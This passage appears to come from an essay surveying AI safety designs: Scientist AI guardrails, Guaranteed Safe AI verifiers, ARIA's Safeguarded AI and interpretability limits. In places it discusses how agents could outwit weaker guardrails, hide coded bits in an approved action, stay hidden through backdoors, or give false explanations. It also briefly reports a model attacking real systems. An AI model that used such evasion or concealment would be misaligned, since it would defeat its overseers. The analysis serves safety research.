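Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate. If the system announces an 11 percent chance that Fernhill will fail, depositors may stay calm and the chance remains 11 percent. If it announces 90 percent, they may rush to withdraw their money, which raises the chance to 90 percent. Training a system only for accuracy does not favor the harmless forecast.

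Bengio and colleagues would instead ask the predictor how likely the bank would be to fail if the system announced a 90 percent chance of failure. This question has only one correct answer. The scaffold could then find the forecasts that would stay accurate once announced and choose among them by a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. If no forecast would stay accurate, it could pick the one that came closest.

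This is probably their most convincing reply, because it moves a choice about the future from an unreadable network to readable code. It works only if the predictor answers these "what if" questions accurately. Fornasiere and colleagues call that an open problem, and there will be no records of how depositors react to Scientist AI's forecasts until it has made some. The July paper suggests creating simple situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

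### Knowledge that stays hidden

A network may contain information that is missing from its answers. For example, its internal activity might reflect strong signs that Fernhill is insolvent, while its answer only matches what a well-informed columnist would say. Alignment researchers call the task of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge".

Scientist AI's factual syntax is meant to help by letting people ask whether the bank will fail instead of what someone would say about it. The Explainer's hypotheses also contribute to the predictions during training, so a hypothesis that doesn't support its conclusion should increase the training error. Bengio and colleagues say this solves only part of the problem, since a network might hold information that it can't express in sentences.

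The network might also learn the wrong meaning for factual syntax. Its verified examples would come mainly from mathematics, computer programs and scientific measurements. In those fields, what is true is nearly always what a careful expert would accept, so the examples alone can't establish which of the two factual syntax is meant to express. The difference matters much more for questions about banks or another AI's motives, where verified answers are scarce.

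Bengio expects that a network without enough information about a field would give probabilities far from 0 and 1. That failure would be fairly safe, unlike a confident answer to the wrong question. Bengio and colleagues assume that the network reads the question correctly, and suggest testing this by asking about the same claim in both forms, in different words and in translation, which would be ordinary black-box tests.

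### A guardrail for existing agents

LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. To stop a harmful action, the guardrail only has to predict the harm. If an investor's AI agent proposed to post "Fernhill Bank will fail this year" from thousands of accounts, the guardrail could estimate the risk of a bank run with and without the posts, and block them if they raised the risk too much.

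The design seems well suited to catching mistakes like the one Claude Mythos 5 made when it attacked real systems. Scientist AI would treat the prompt's statement that there was no internet access as its writer's claim, and weigh it against signs that the systems were real. Nobody has tested whether it would have reached the right conclusion. But a guardrail that doesn't assume the agent's beliefs are true has a better chance of catching this kind of mistake than a monitor that follows the agent's reasoning.

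Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a fully adversarial agent could always find a way past an imperfect guardrail, and he doesn't expect any guardrail to be perfect. He sees this first version as a way to reduce risk and gain time for the more ambitious one.

He agreed that a guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing cost. A guardrail that specialises in predicting harm might cost less, but he warned that an agent could outwit a guardrail less intelligent than itself. LawZero's first guardrail may be an existing open model with some extra training. This would be much cheaper than starting from scratch, but the mathematical guarantee would no longer apply, and the model might keep behaviours learned in its original training.

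### Costs and progress

Bengio expects Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size, because it can use the same kinds of network and much of the same text. He thinks a convincing demonstration would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions. He also thinks Scientist AI could be more capable than current models because its reasoning would be more structured. Sceptics worry that a system that never acts would learn less about cause and effect. Bengio replies that it could learn from records of what people and other AIs have done, and that an agent built on the predictor could propose experiments for the guardrail to check.

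LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In July 2026, Nvidia provided computing resources to train and evaluate parts of the system (LawZero, 2026). Two months later, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will help set up a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada. Bengio estimates that this should be enough for a demonstration but not a full-scale model.

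He told 80,000 Hours that the data-conversion software and a small guardrail could come fairly soon, while the agent might take years. LawZero plans to train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to give existing models increasing amounts of the new training and see whether they become less deceptive without losing capability.

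The second comparison may be hard to interpret, because a lower score would not necessarily mean the new method had made a model less capable. Bengio said his team found that most open models score worse on standard benchmarks after a little extra training on anything, probably because their developers fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. LawZero does not appear to have published results from either experiment yet.

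## Guaranteed Safe AI: proofs about what a system will do

The safety argument for Scientist AI depends on how developers train the network. Two years earlier, Bengio had co-written a proposal that doesn't rely on training for safety. The AI can be an ordinary black box, but before it can act, a separate program must confirm a mathematical proof that the action is acceptable.

### World model, specification and verifier

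*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that put a world model, a specification and a verifier between an AI and the world. The verifier proves that the AI's output meets the specification, provided that the world model is correct. If a full proof isn't feasible, the verifier may instead prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

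The AI can stay opaque because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works, without understanding or trusting whoever suggested it. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, however hard it was to find.

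People then have to be able to read the world model and the specification, but not the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this may be easier than making the AI itself readable. The rules of chess are much simpler than any method for playing chess well, and a readable description of a power grid may be simpler than a readable AI that runs the grid well. They add that only experience can show whether this is true in a given field.

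### A battery that keeps a grid within limits

Suppose an opaque AI controls a large battery on an island's power grid. The grid should run at 50 hertz, and equipment may fail if the frequency strays by more than 0.5 hertz. Once a second, the AI proposes how much power the battery should supply or absorb. The design could work as follows, using invented numbers.

**World model.** Let x be the number of hertz above 50 (negative if below), u the megawatts that the battery supplies (negative if it absorbs power), and d the surplus or shortfall from everything else on the grid. One second later, the frequency will have changed to

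x + 0.01 × (u + d)

The battery can supply or absorb up to 30 megawatts. The model assumes that d always lies between −20 and 20, but doesn't predict its value.

**Specification.** x must always stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

The **verifier** approves a proposal only if x would stay within the limits even under the worst possible d. Since 20 megawatts can shift the frequency by 0.2 hertz, x + 0.01u must lie between −0.3 and 0.3.

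If the frequency is 50.2 hertz and the AI proposes supplying 15 megawatts, the sum is 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35. The verifier rejects the proposal because the frequency could reach 50.55 hertz. If the AI proposes absorbing 10 megawatts, the sum is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the verifier approves.

After a rejection, a simple backup controller runs the battery and pushes the frequency back towards 50, using up to 30 megawatts. Even from the upper limit of 0.5, it brings x down to 0.2, and the worst d can then raise it only to 0.4. The backup therefore always has an acceptable move. This proves that if the frequency starts within the limits, it stays there whatever the AI proposes, even if the AI is incompetent or hostile.

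A real grid has far more variables, and people may not be able to find a direct proof that a neural network keeps it stable. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Nora Ammann suggests training AI to find certificates instead. One kind, a Lyapunov function, assigns a number to every state of the grid, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number falls at every step, the grid has to settle down. Checking that the number always falls takes much less computation than finding a function for which it does.

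### What the proof leaves out

The proof about the battery depends on the world model, which wrongly ignores how much charge the battery holds. If the rest of the grid ran 20 megawatts short for hours, the battery would go flat, and neither the AI nor the backup could do anything about it. A power station that failed suddenly could also push d far below −20, and a faulty meter could give the verifier the wrong x.

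The specification doesn't rule out other problems. The AI could keep the frequency steady while paying far too much for power, or it could mislead the grid's staff if it had a way to message them.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how doubts about the model carry over to the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then after n steps people should believe that the system has met the specification with a probability of at least

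(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one step a second and an ε of one in a million, this is about 92 percent after a day and 7 percent after a month. The true figures may be much better, because an error in the model need not cause harm. But even a valid proof may guarantee very little over a long period unless the model is extremely reliable.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that compares incoming measurements with the model and switches to a backup when the two disagree. This fails if the backup depends on the same mistake, as it does in the grid example, where the backup uses the same battery.

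### The case against testing alone

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release. Someone could also give a network a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Improvised tests get a 1, standardised tests get a 2, and automated searches for inputs that cause failures get a 4 or 5. Strong guarantees begin at 8, where testers can calculate how much they have left to cover.

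Their engineering example is bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. This is good evidence that theory is valuable. But bridge engineers also measure the strength of their materials and add safety margins, so the example doesn't show that theory is enough without experiments.

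A guarantee about the grid needs measurements too, since only records of the grid can show whether 20 megawatts is a safe limit for d. But these measurements avoid one of the worst problems with testing AI, which is that a model with evaluation awareness might behave better because it is being watched. The design replaces some questions about what an AI would do with questions about its surroundings, which are often easier to study.

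Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio of methods that still includes testing, ranging from easy evaluations to ambitious proofs, because nobody knows which methods will be ready when dangerous systems arrive.

### Whether anyone can model the harms that matter

The best-known critique is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He points out that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a proof of how any engineered system will behave in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to check its landing software for internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

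He thinks the harms people fear most from AI are even harder to model than a landing. Proving that a new virus is harmless, he argues, would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be harder to model than a virus, because a chatbot's answer could end up in a speech or an email to anyone in the world, so the modeller doesn't know whose mind to model. Misinformation is also hard to define, since even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context.

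Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it is enough to know that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without knowing the exact temperature. Formal methods researchers call a model a sound overapproximation if it includes every possible outcome along with some impossible ones. The range for d in the grid example is a sound overapproximation as long as d never leaves it.

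Ammann applies this idea to viruses. A virus has to get into human cells to infect someone, so a checker could compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. The checker wouldn't have to simulate a whole body, but it would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too.

This answers the claim that only a complete simulation would be enough well, but it narrows the guarantee. The check wouldn't detect a gene for a toxin or a virus that destroys crops. It also assumes that scientists can reliably rule out an interaction between two proteins, which would take a great many experiments.

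Some of the disagreement is about what the advocates promised. A reader of Dickson's essay objected that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested only machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, made a similar point in a comment on Ammann's reply, imagining a safety board that approves a list of DNA sequences and a proof that the machine makes nothing else. That is much more feasible, because people judge the biology and the proof covers only the machine. But the 2024 paper also describes an AI that could verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harm stays below a set limit, and Dickson's criticism of that version seems right.

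He also asks how a buyer could know that the physical machine matches the one the proof describes, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-proof hardware. Dickson thinks such guarantees would also need intensive, continuous inspections.

### How much of AI's work a proof could cover

Ammann accepts that the approach works best where scientists understand a system well and small differences don't quickly grow into large ones, as in power grids and supply chains. It isn't a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. So Ammann and Dickson agree that nobody should expect a proof that a chatbot will never misinform people.

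Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a widely used program for testing software, thinks this concession makes the case much weaker. Commenting on Ammann's reply, he complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed fields to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that they are important. He called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that the three-part design only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world.

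He added that monitoring a system for surprises would be pointless if its designers had a guarantee. That seems unfair, since the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring checks whether it is. His complaint about scope is harder to answer. Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work the method could cover, and nobody in the discussion gave an estimate. Ammann hopes to cover many fields by producing a separate guarantee for each.

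The approach also has to deal with AI that might manipulate people through its answers. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that a solution is the only possible one. The AI could then either give that solution or decline to answer, so it could convey at most one bit of information. But few practical tasks have only one acceptable answer. When the island's grid is at 50.2 hertz, the verifier would approve any whole number of megawatts from −30 to 10. With these 41 choices, the AI could hide more than five bits of a coded message every second. Ammann says designers could instead limit how much information the choice contains, which would be less rigorous but more practical.

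### The price of a proof written by hand

Verified software was rare for decades because it was expensive. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. *Proof Statistics*, published by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, reports that the proof the team completed in 2009 showed that 7,500 lines of code followed a precise specification. The proof took about 200,000 lines, or roughly 3,500 printed pages, and left another 1,200 lines of code unverified.

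*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that the kernel took 2.2 person-years to build and about 20 more to prove correct. Nearly half of the proof effort went into tools that later projects could reuse. The total came to $362 per line of code, and the team thought it could do the same for a new kernel for $127 per line. The industry's rule of thumb for conventional high-level certification was $1,000 per line, so this was cheap for such strong assurance. But at $362 per line, a program of ten million lines would cost $3.6 billion, even if the effort grew only in proportion to its size. A small improvement to the kernel that took a day to write typically took one person another two or three days to verify.

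Testing and student projects had revealed 16 bugs in seL4's code before verification began in earnest, and verification revealed 144 more. Many of these were simple mistakes, but they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or make it insecure. In a later project run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter.

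### Proofs written by AI

AI has greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system, and several programs that run on it. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, most of them written by the agents. The project took 102 days, including the development of its framework.

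| | seL4 | xv6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed | 2009 | 2026 |
| Code verified | 7,500 lines | 6,657 lines, plus several programs |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Who wrote the proof | People | Mostly AI agents |
| Time | About 20 person-years | 102 days |

Even full-time work by both researchers for 102 days would total well under one person-year. The comparison is rough because the proofs cover different things and the later project could use methods that other researchers had developed since the earlier one.

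Under one of the theorems, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the computer can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. This must hold for every order in which eight processor cores might carry out their work, and even if the power fails at any moment. A proof of this rules out a very large number of possible faults. The project found 11 bugs in xv6, which was not written with verification in mind.

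Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to read the 1.6 million lines, because Rocq, an established proof-checking program, confirmed that each step follows from earlier ones. An AI that misunderstood the task or tried to cheat would still have to produce steps that Rocq accepts. But the researchers had to design the overall approach and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

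Other projects have had similar results. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou had an AI agent write a substantial proof about a compiler (a program that translates code). No human wrote any of the proof code, but the agent could use a closely related proof, which had taken experts several months, as a template. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* combines a language model with conventional proof tools and proves up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4.

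### Where mistakes can still hide

Once AI can write the proofs, the main risk is proving the wrong thing. Tobias Philipp's *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a coding agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software and a verification program that confirmed 49,280 claims about it. Supervising the agent cost about 20 to 40 times less than verifying the code by hand, but the proofs did not reveal several critical defects.

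The xv6 theorem shows that a precise specification can still leave out something people want. It limits what the computer may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a computer that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point this out and suggest an ordinary test, running the system to see that it responds. They also did not prove that one program can't leak data to another, which would matter a lot on a shared computer.

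World models can also contain mistakes. For the processor, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used an existing formal description from RISC-V International, the organisation responsible for the processor's design standard, and the project found a bug in that description. Verification can expose errors in its own assumptions, but it isn't guaranteed to expose all of them. A processor is also about the easiest part of the world to model, because people designed it and documented it in detail.

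Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, and that people will have to audit these carefully. The programme is paying for tools to help them, such as ones that find surprising cases a specification allows. In the grid example, a tool might show an engineer a day on which the frequency stays within limits because the AI has cut off a hospital. The engineer could then add a rule against that. Some choices about what to specify are political, such as how much blackout risk to accept for cheaper electricity. The programme has also sought social scientists to study how the people affected could help make these choices.

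Rocq can reject an invalid proof automatically, but no program can confirm that a specification includes everything people care about. If an AI drafts the specification and also suggests which cases auditors should examine, it could steer them away from a flaw. Bowkis and colleagues' warning about automating tasks that people judge poorly applies much more to these audits than to the proofs.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

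Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is probably the largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice. Its first director was David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper. The programme's original aims, set out in a thesis in early 2024, were to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind "gatekeepers", systems that check each output before it can affect the world.

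ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation that would develop the machine learning for such systems. It cancelled the funding in November 2025, when it was about to choose a team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon have many of the abilities the organisation was meant to develop, and that ARIA would more likely than not have chosen no team.

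ARIA then dropped a second part of the plan, a round of funding for further work on uses such as energy networks and clinical trials. The round was meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than giving everyone access to a general chatbot. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA dropped it because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis "that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". In other words, companies were already releasing such models without gatekeepers. ARIA let the teams it had already funded finish their projects.

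By May 2026, Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a new thesis. It says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. The £18 million went to open-source tools for AI-written proofs, and cybersecurity became the first application. ARIA now invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles. The programme also plans empirical testing, in which a separate team of professional attackers tries to break the software after each cycle.

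Someone could reasonably see this as a retreat. The original plan would have let a powerful AI act only through a gatekeeper, whereas under the new one an AI that writes a provably secure firewall may also do anything else its users ask, without proof. ARIA has also postponed much of the physical work where Dickson expected the most trouble, though it did not give his objections as a reason. It still hopes to extend the programme to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

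The other reading is that the programme found a better use for opaque AI. Models that nobody understands can now produce software that people have much more reason to trust, and the results with xv6 suggest this could become cheap enough for important systems. Secure software would also limit the damage a misaligned AI could do, but it wouldn't stop every attack. Claude Mythos 5 got into a security company's database with leaked credentials, and a verified login system would still admit anyone who presented a valid password.

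Both readings fit the facts, but the first matters more for whether proofs could replace empirical safety work. The programme now aims to verify what AI produces in selected fields and leaves the safety of the AI itself largely to others. Ammann writes in the thesis that the programme's potential gains from AI still depend on how aligned and reliable the models are, and treats whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030 as an open question.

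## Whether a readable system is a verifiable one

A gatekeeper lets people rely on an AI's output without reading the AI. The fourth premise of the argument for replacement, by contrast, is that reading or checking a system is enough to establish that it is safe. Establishing safety this way requires people to understand each part, predict what the parts do together, and know that this behaviour is safe. They can do any one of these without the others.

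### A million rules and a laptop

Suppose a bank decides on loans using an ordered rule list like Rudin's, but with a million rules. Anyone can understand a single rule, such as "if the applicant rents and has missed three payments, refuse". But rule 700,000 applies only to people whom none of the 699,999 earlier rules covered, so its effect depends on all of them. Reading the whole list at one rule every ten seconds, day and night, would take nearly four months.

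In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model decomposable if each part has an intuitive explanation, and simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. The bank's list is decomposable but not simulatable. Lipton concludes that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a single readable part can mislead. In a simple model of flu risk, vaccination may seem to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model includes age.

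A computer can predict what the list will do in any one case by running it, but predicting what it will do in every case is harder. If the bank records 40 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are about a trillion possible applicants, and a program could try them all. With 100 facts there are about 10³⁰, so the program would need a method that avoids trying each one, and such a method may not exist for that list. If it does, the bank could prove something about every applicant even though nobody understands the list as a whole.

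A laptop is easier to understand than its number of parts suggests, because people designed it in layers. No one can explain what every logic gate does while a web page loads, but the engineers who design the processor can rely on a short description of the memory, which other engineers understand in detail. This is enough to predict what a laptop will do in ordinary use, but not to rule out surprises. The seL4 kernel's developers could read every line and still missed bugs that verification later revealed. Even a laptop that works exactly as its designers intended will send a fraudulent email if someone uses it to do so.

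Lipton describes a model that estimated patients' risk of dying from pneumonia and gave those with asthma a lower risk. This was accurate for the patients in the records, because hospitals had treated those with asthma more aggressively. But it would have been unsafe to use the model to decide who needed urgent care, because patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that had protected them. Readability would help, since a doctor who saw the rule about asthma could object to it. But the doctor would be relying on knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma, which the model didn't contain.

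### Whether understanding the parts can scale

In 2020 the alignment researcher Daniel Filan argued that developers should understand a network's mechanisms before letting it act in the world. He had earlier described the goal as turning a network into something like a readable program, with steps such as "sort" or "detect cats". People could break each step into smaller ones until they reached a piece they could work through with pen and paper within an hour. Developers could then check the program for routines that deceive people, without having to provoke the deception. Filan hoped to make this feasible with training methods that favour separate, understandable modules.

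One critic expected a highly capable network to contain so many interacting modules that no team could follow them. Another roughly estimated that researchers had spent about ten person-years, at a cost of perhaps $2.5 million, on understanding one image classifier that cost about $50 to train. The second critic expected later efforts to cost less because researchers had learned what to look for, but also expected the difficulty to grow faster than the network, and to grow further once AI used concepts that people don't have.

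The critic, who had studied computer science, also said he didn't understand the mechanisms of a laptop, even though people had designed it to be understandable and written textbooks about it. Filan replied that the manufacturer understands it well enough. He said its engineers know what the intermediate parts do and how they combine, and can treat the remaining faults as a small random error rate.

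The critic answered that manufacturers have this understanding because they built laptops from parts they already understood. A trained network is more like a laptop that fell from the sky before anyone had made one. Developers could build an AI one module at a time, understanding each one, but they would probably fall behind competitors who trained everything together. As a compromise, the critic suggested that developers train a moderately capable system, work out what its modules do, and build the next system from those modules.

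Olah gave the best reply to worries about scale two years later, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. A network can receive far more possible inputs than anyone could examine, but so can an ordinary program. Engineers can still work out how an unfamiliar program works because its code is much shorter than a list of everything it does. A network's weights are also a finite description, and people eventually understand programs as large as operating systems. Olah expects networks to be at least as hard to understand. He thinks the essential step is to divide a network's activity into pieces with separate meanings, much as a programmer divides memory into variables.

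This is a good argument that size alone doesn't make understanding impossible. But programmers still find serious security flaws in operating systems they have maintained for decades. They understand these systems well enough to repair and improve them, which is a lower standard than showing that a system will never do something catastrophic. Filan hoped that errors in people's understanding of different modules would be unrelated, so that they would make the AI less capable rather than dangerous. As with separately written aircraft software, someone would have to test whether the errors are unrelated.

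The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, still pursues mechanistic explanations of trained networks to detect misalignment. Its executive director calls this "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*. An overview of ARC's research lists other things the plan needs, including two that understanding the network would not provide: a way to deal with the inputs a model receives in real use and a precise definition of which behaviour to reward.

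### Whether the design settles what the AI does

Johannes Mayer's 2024 post *Goal: Understand Intelligence* proposes that programmers write the algorithms of intelligence themselves, so that they would know how the system learns, predicts and plans. These algorithms would never change. Only the system's world model, the picture of the world it builds from its data, would change.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied with a dilemma. Programmers can't type in every fact about the world, down to the colour of tyres. But if the system learns facts from unlabelled data, its world model will fill with entries such as "entity 92852384 implies entity 8593483", with a probability attached. People could understand the format of every entry without knowing what any entry was about. The system's goals would also refer to these nameless entities.

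Mayer thought that even this would be great progress, since people don't understand the internal structure of neural networks at all. Someone who understood the learning algorithm might also be able to make the world model's structure clearer, much as programmers keep code readable by avoiding commands that jump around in it. Byrnes expected only a modest gain. He thought an image classifier written as five million lines of code, with a million meaningless variable names, would be only slightly easier to read than one with 100 million weights. He added that the algorithms that train and run today's networks are already readable code, and that only what the networks learn is obscure.

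Their more important disagreement was about whether knowing how a world model works would reveal much about safety. Byrnes's example was the difference between advising a person and manipulating them. Suppose an AI tells a patient that most people recover well from an operation. This is advice if the AI chose the sentence because it is true and helps the patient decide, but manipulation if the AI was trying to get a signature and would have said something false if that worked better. Both versions of the AI need the same facts about the operation and the patient's fears, and could store these facts in the same format. Byrnes suggested that Mayer assume some existing format, such as a Bayesian network, and work out what followed about manipulation. Byrnes guessed that very little would.

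Mayer answered that a builder who knew how the system stores concepts could limit it to the ones a task needs. An AI that designs solar cells might then be unable to think about human psychology. Byrnes objected that psychology is useful even for designing solar cells, because an AI that can persuade people to give it money and laboratories can run more experiments. An algorithm that learns about cars by watching a street will also learn about the people on it. Mayer also proposed limiting how many steps ahead the system can plan. But nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan takes, and it may take fewer than the plan people want the system to make.

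Another commenter on Mayer's post gave what is probably the strongest answer to Byrnes. If engineers knew how to write a planner that works with any goal, they could store the goal separately and know what it was. Simple chess programs already work this way, with one part that searches through moves and another that scores positions. Developers would no longer have to guess which goals training had produced. That would remove a major source of misalignment, so some facts about how a system is built do matter a lot for safety.

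A clear separation between goals and knowledge would not remove the whole problem. People might know the goal, as a commenter noted in a further reply, and still be unable to predict how the system would apply it in new situations or whether it would keep applying it the same way after learning more. An instruction to serve the patient's interests also has to refer to an entry in the world model, and people would have to check that the entry represents those interests. Byrnes is therefore right that the format of a world model doesn't make an AI safe, but he probably underrates how much such a separation would help.

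Even if people could read a model's concepts perfectly, they would still have decisions to make. *Is Interpretability All We Need?* describes a hypothetical warning light that comes on whenever a language model is playing a supervillain. The light would be no cause for concern if the model were helping with a superhero comic, but it would be alarming if the model were helping to plan a disarmament conference. Somebody still has to list the behaviours to look for, make sure the detector rarely misses them, and decide what to do when the light comes on.

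### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, seems to make the fourth premise hopeless. It concerns properties of a program's behavior, such as whether it ever gives a harmful answer, rather than properties of its code. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain why. Suppose someone claims to have a checker that takes any program and always correctly answers "safe" or "harmful". Then anyone could write a program with these instructions:

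1. Run the checker on this program's own code.
2. If it answers "safe", do something harmful.
3. If it answers "harmful", print "hello" and stop.

Either answer would be wrong, so the checker can't exist. The argument gives the checker the program's complete code, so the obstacle isn't that the program is opaque. Readable code can be just as hard to predict. Imagine a program that goes through all positive whole numbers a, b and c and all whole-number powers n above 2, and does something harmful if it ever finds that

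aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and does harm only if it finds one. A programmer could understand its instructions in a minute, but to know that it will never do harm, they would have to know that the theorem is true, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

However, Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every program, and developers can choose to build only programs they can check. Melo and colleagues propose starting with a few parts that provably have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. For instance, if every part outputs a number between 0 and 10, and the only way to combine parts is to average their outputs, developers know the result will be between 0 and 10 without examining the finished system, however many parts it has.

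Melo and colleagues concentrate on halting, the property that a system always finishes. A network with a fixed number of layers always halts. A language model may keep writing until a limit stops it, and an agent that calls the model repeatedly needs its own limit. If a system always halts and its inputs are L bits long, a program could in principle check it on all 2ᴸ inputs. But L is about 300 for a text of fewer than 40 characters, which gives more possible inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

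Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a less demanding method. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default, so users receive only outputs that the judge accepts. The judge needs extra computing, the system becomes less accurate whenever it gives the default, and the time limit cuts off tasks that need more steps.

It might also reduce generality. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses undecidability to argue that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably. If so, a checkable system could never be fully general. But a powerful program could still be checkable even though no procedure can check every program, and real computers have limited memory and time anyway. Melo and colleagues present no experiments, so developers would have to build a system from proven parts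 to find out how capable it can be.

They also stress that a system that always halts is not necessarily aligned. Their guarantee is only as good as the judge, which is itself a specification and which they assume someone has already written. The guarantee also applies to any model that halts, including a black box. It comes from restricting the model's outputs, as with the gatekeepers of Guaranteed Safe AI, so it does little to support the idea that reading a system is enough to verify it.

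### When training rewards the appearance of readability

Developers who want readable models may measure readability and train models to score better on it. A model can improve its score by becoming easier to understand, or by changing only what the measurement picks up. Suppose that 10 percent of models have a harmful flaw, and that 90 percent of the harmless models and 10 percent of the flawed ones pass an inspection. A model that passes has about a 1 percent chance of being flawed. Now suppose that developers train models to pass, and 90 percent of the flawed ones also pass. A model that passes then has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, the same as before the inspection.

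*Pando* (2026) shows that a model can be trained to give clear but false explanations of its decisions. Researchers trained some models to decide by one rule and to explain their answers by another. A model might approve a request because of its logging setting but cite the user's access to tools as the reason. When questioned, these models gave confident and consistently misleading explanations. The researchers caused the mismatch deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often it arises by accident.

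Training a model against a signal doesn't always ruin the signal. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to train language models to be less toxic. The probes remained useful when the models learned from pairs of better and worse answers, but another common training method showed no such advantage. New probes trained afterwards consistently detected toxicity well. This is encouraging, although the measurements were noisy and toxicity is much easier to label than deception. Developers who train a model this way would need to keep some checks out of the training and build new ones afterwards.

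Madsen and colleagues argue that designers should tie explanations to a model's predictions during training, because several different explanations can fit an ordinary model equally well, and choosing one can be arbitrary. This makes it harder for a model to give an explanation unrelated to its answer, but concept leakage can still make the explanation incomplete. Full access to a network also doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a deliberately hidden flaw. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how visible a planted behaviour is to interpretability methods depends strongly on how researchers trained it in.

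### What people would still have to test

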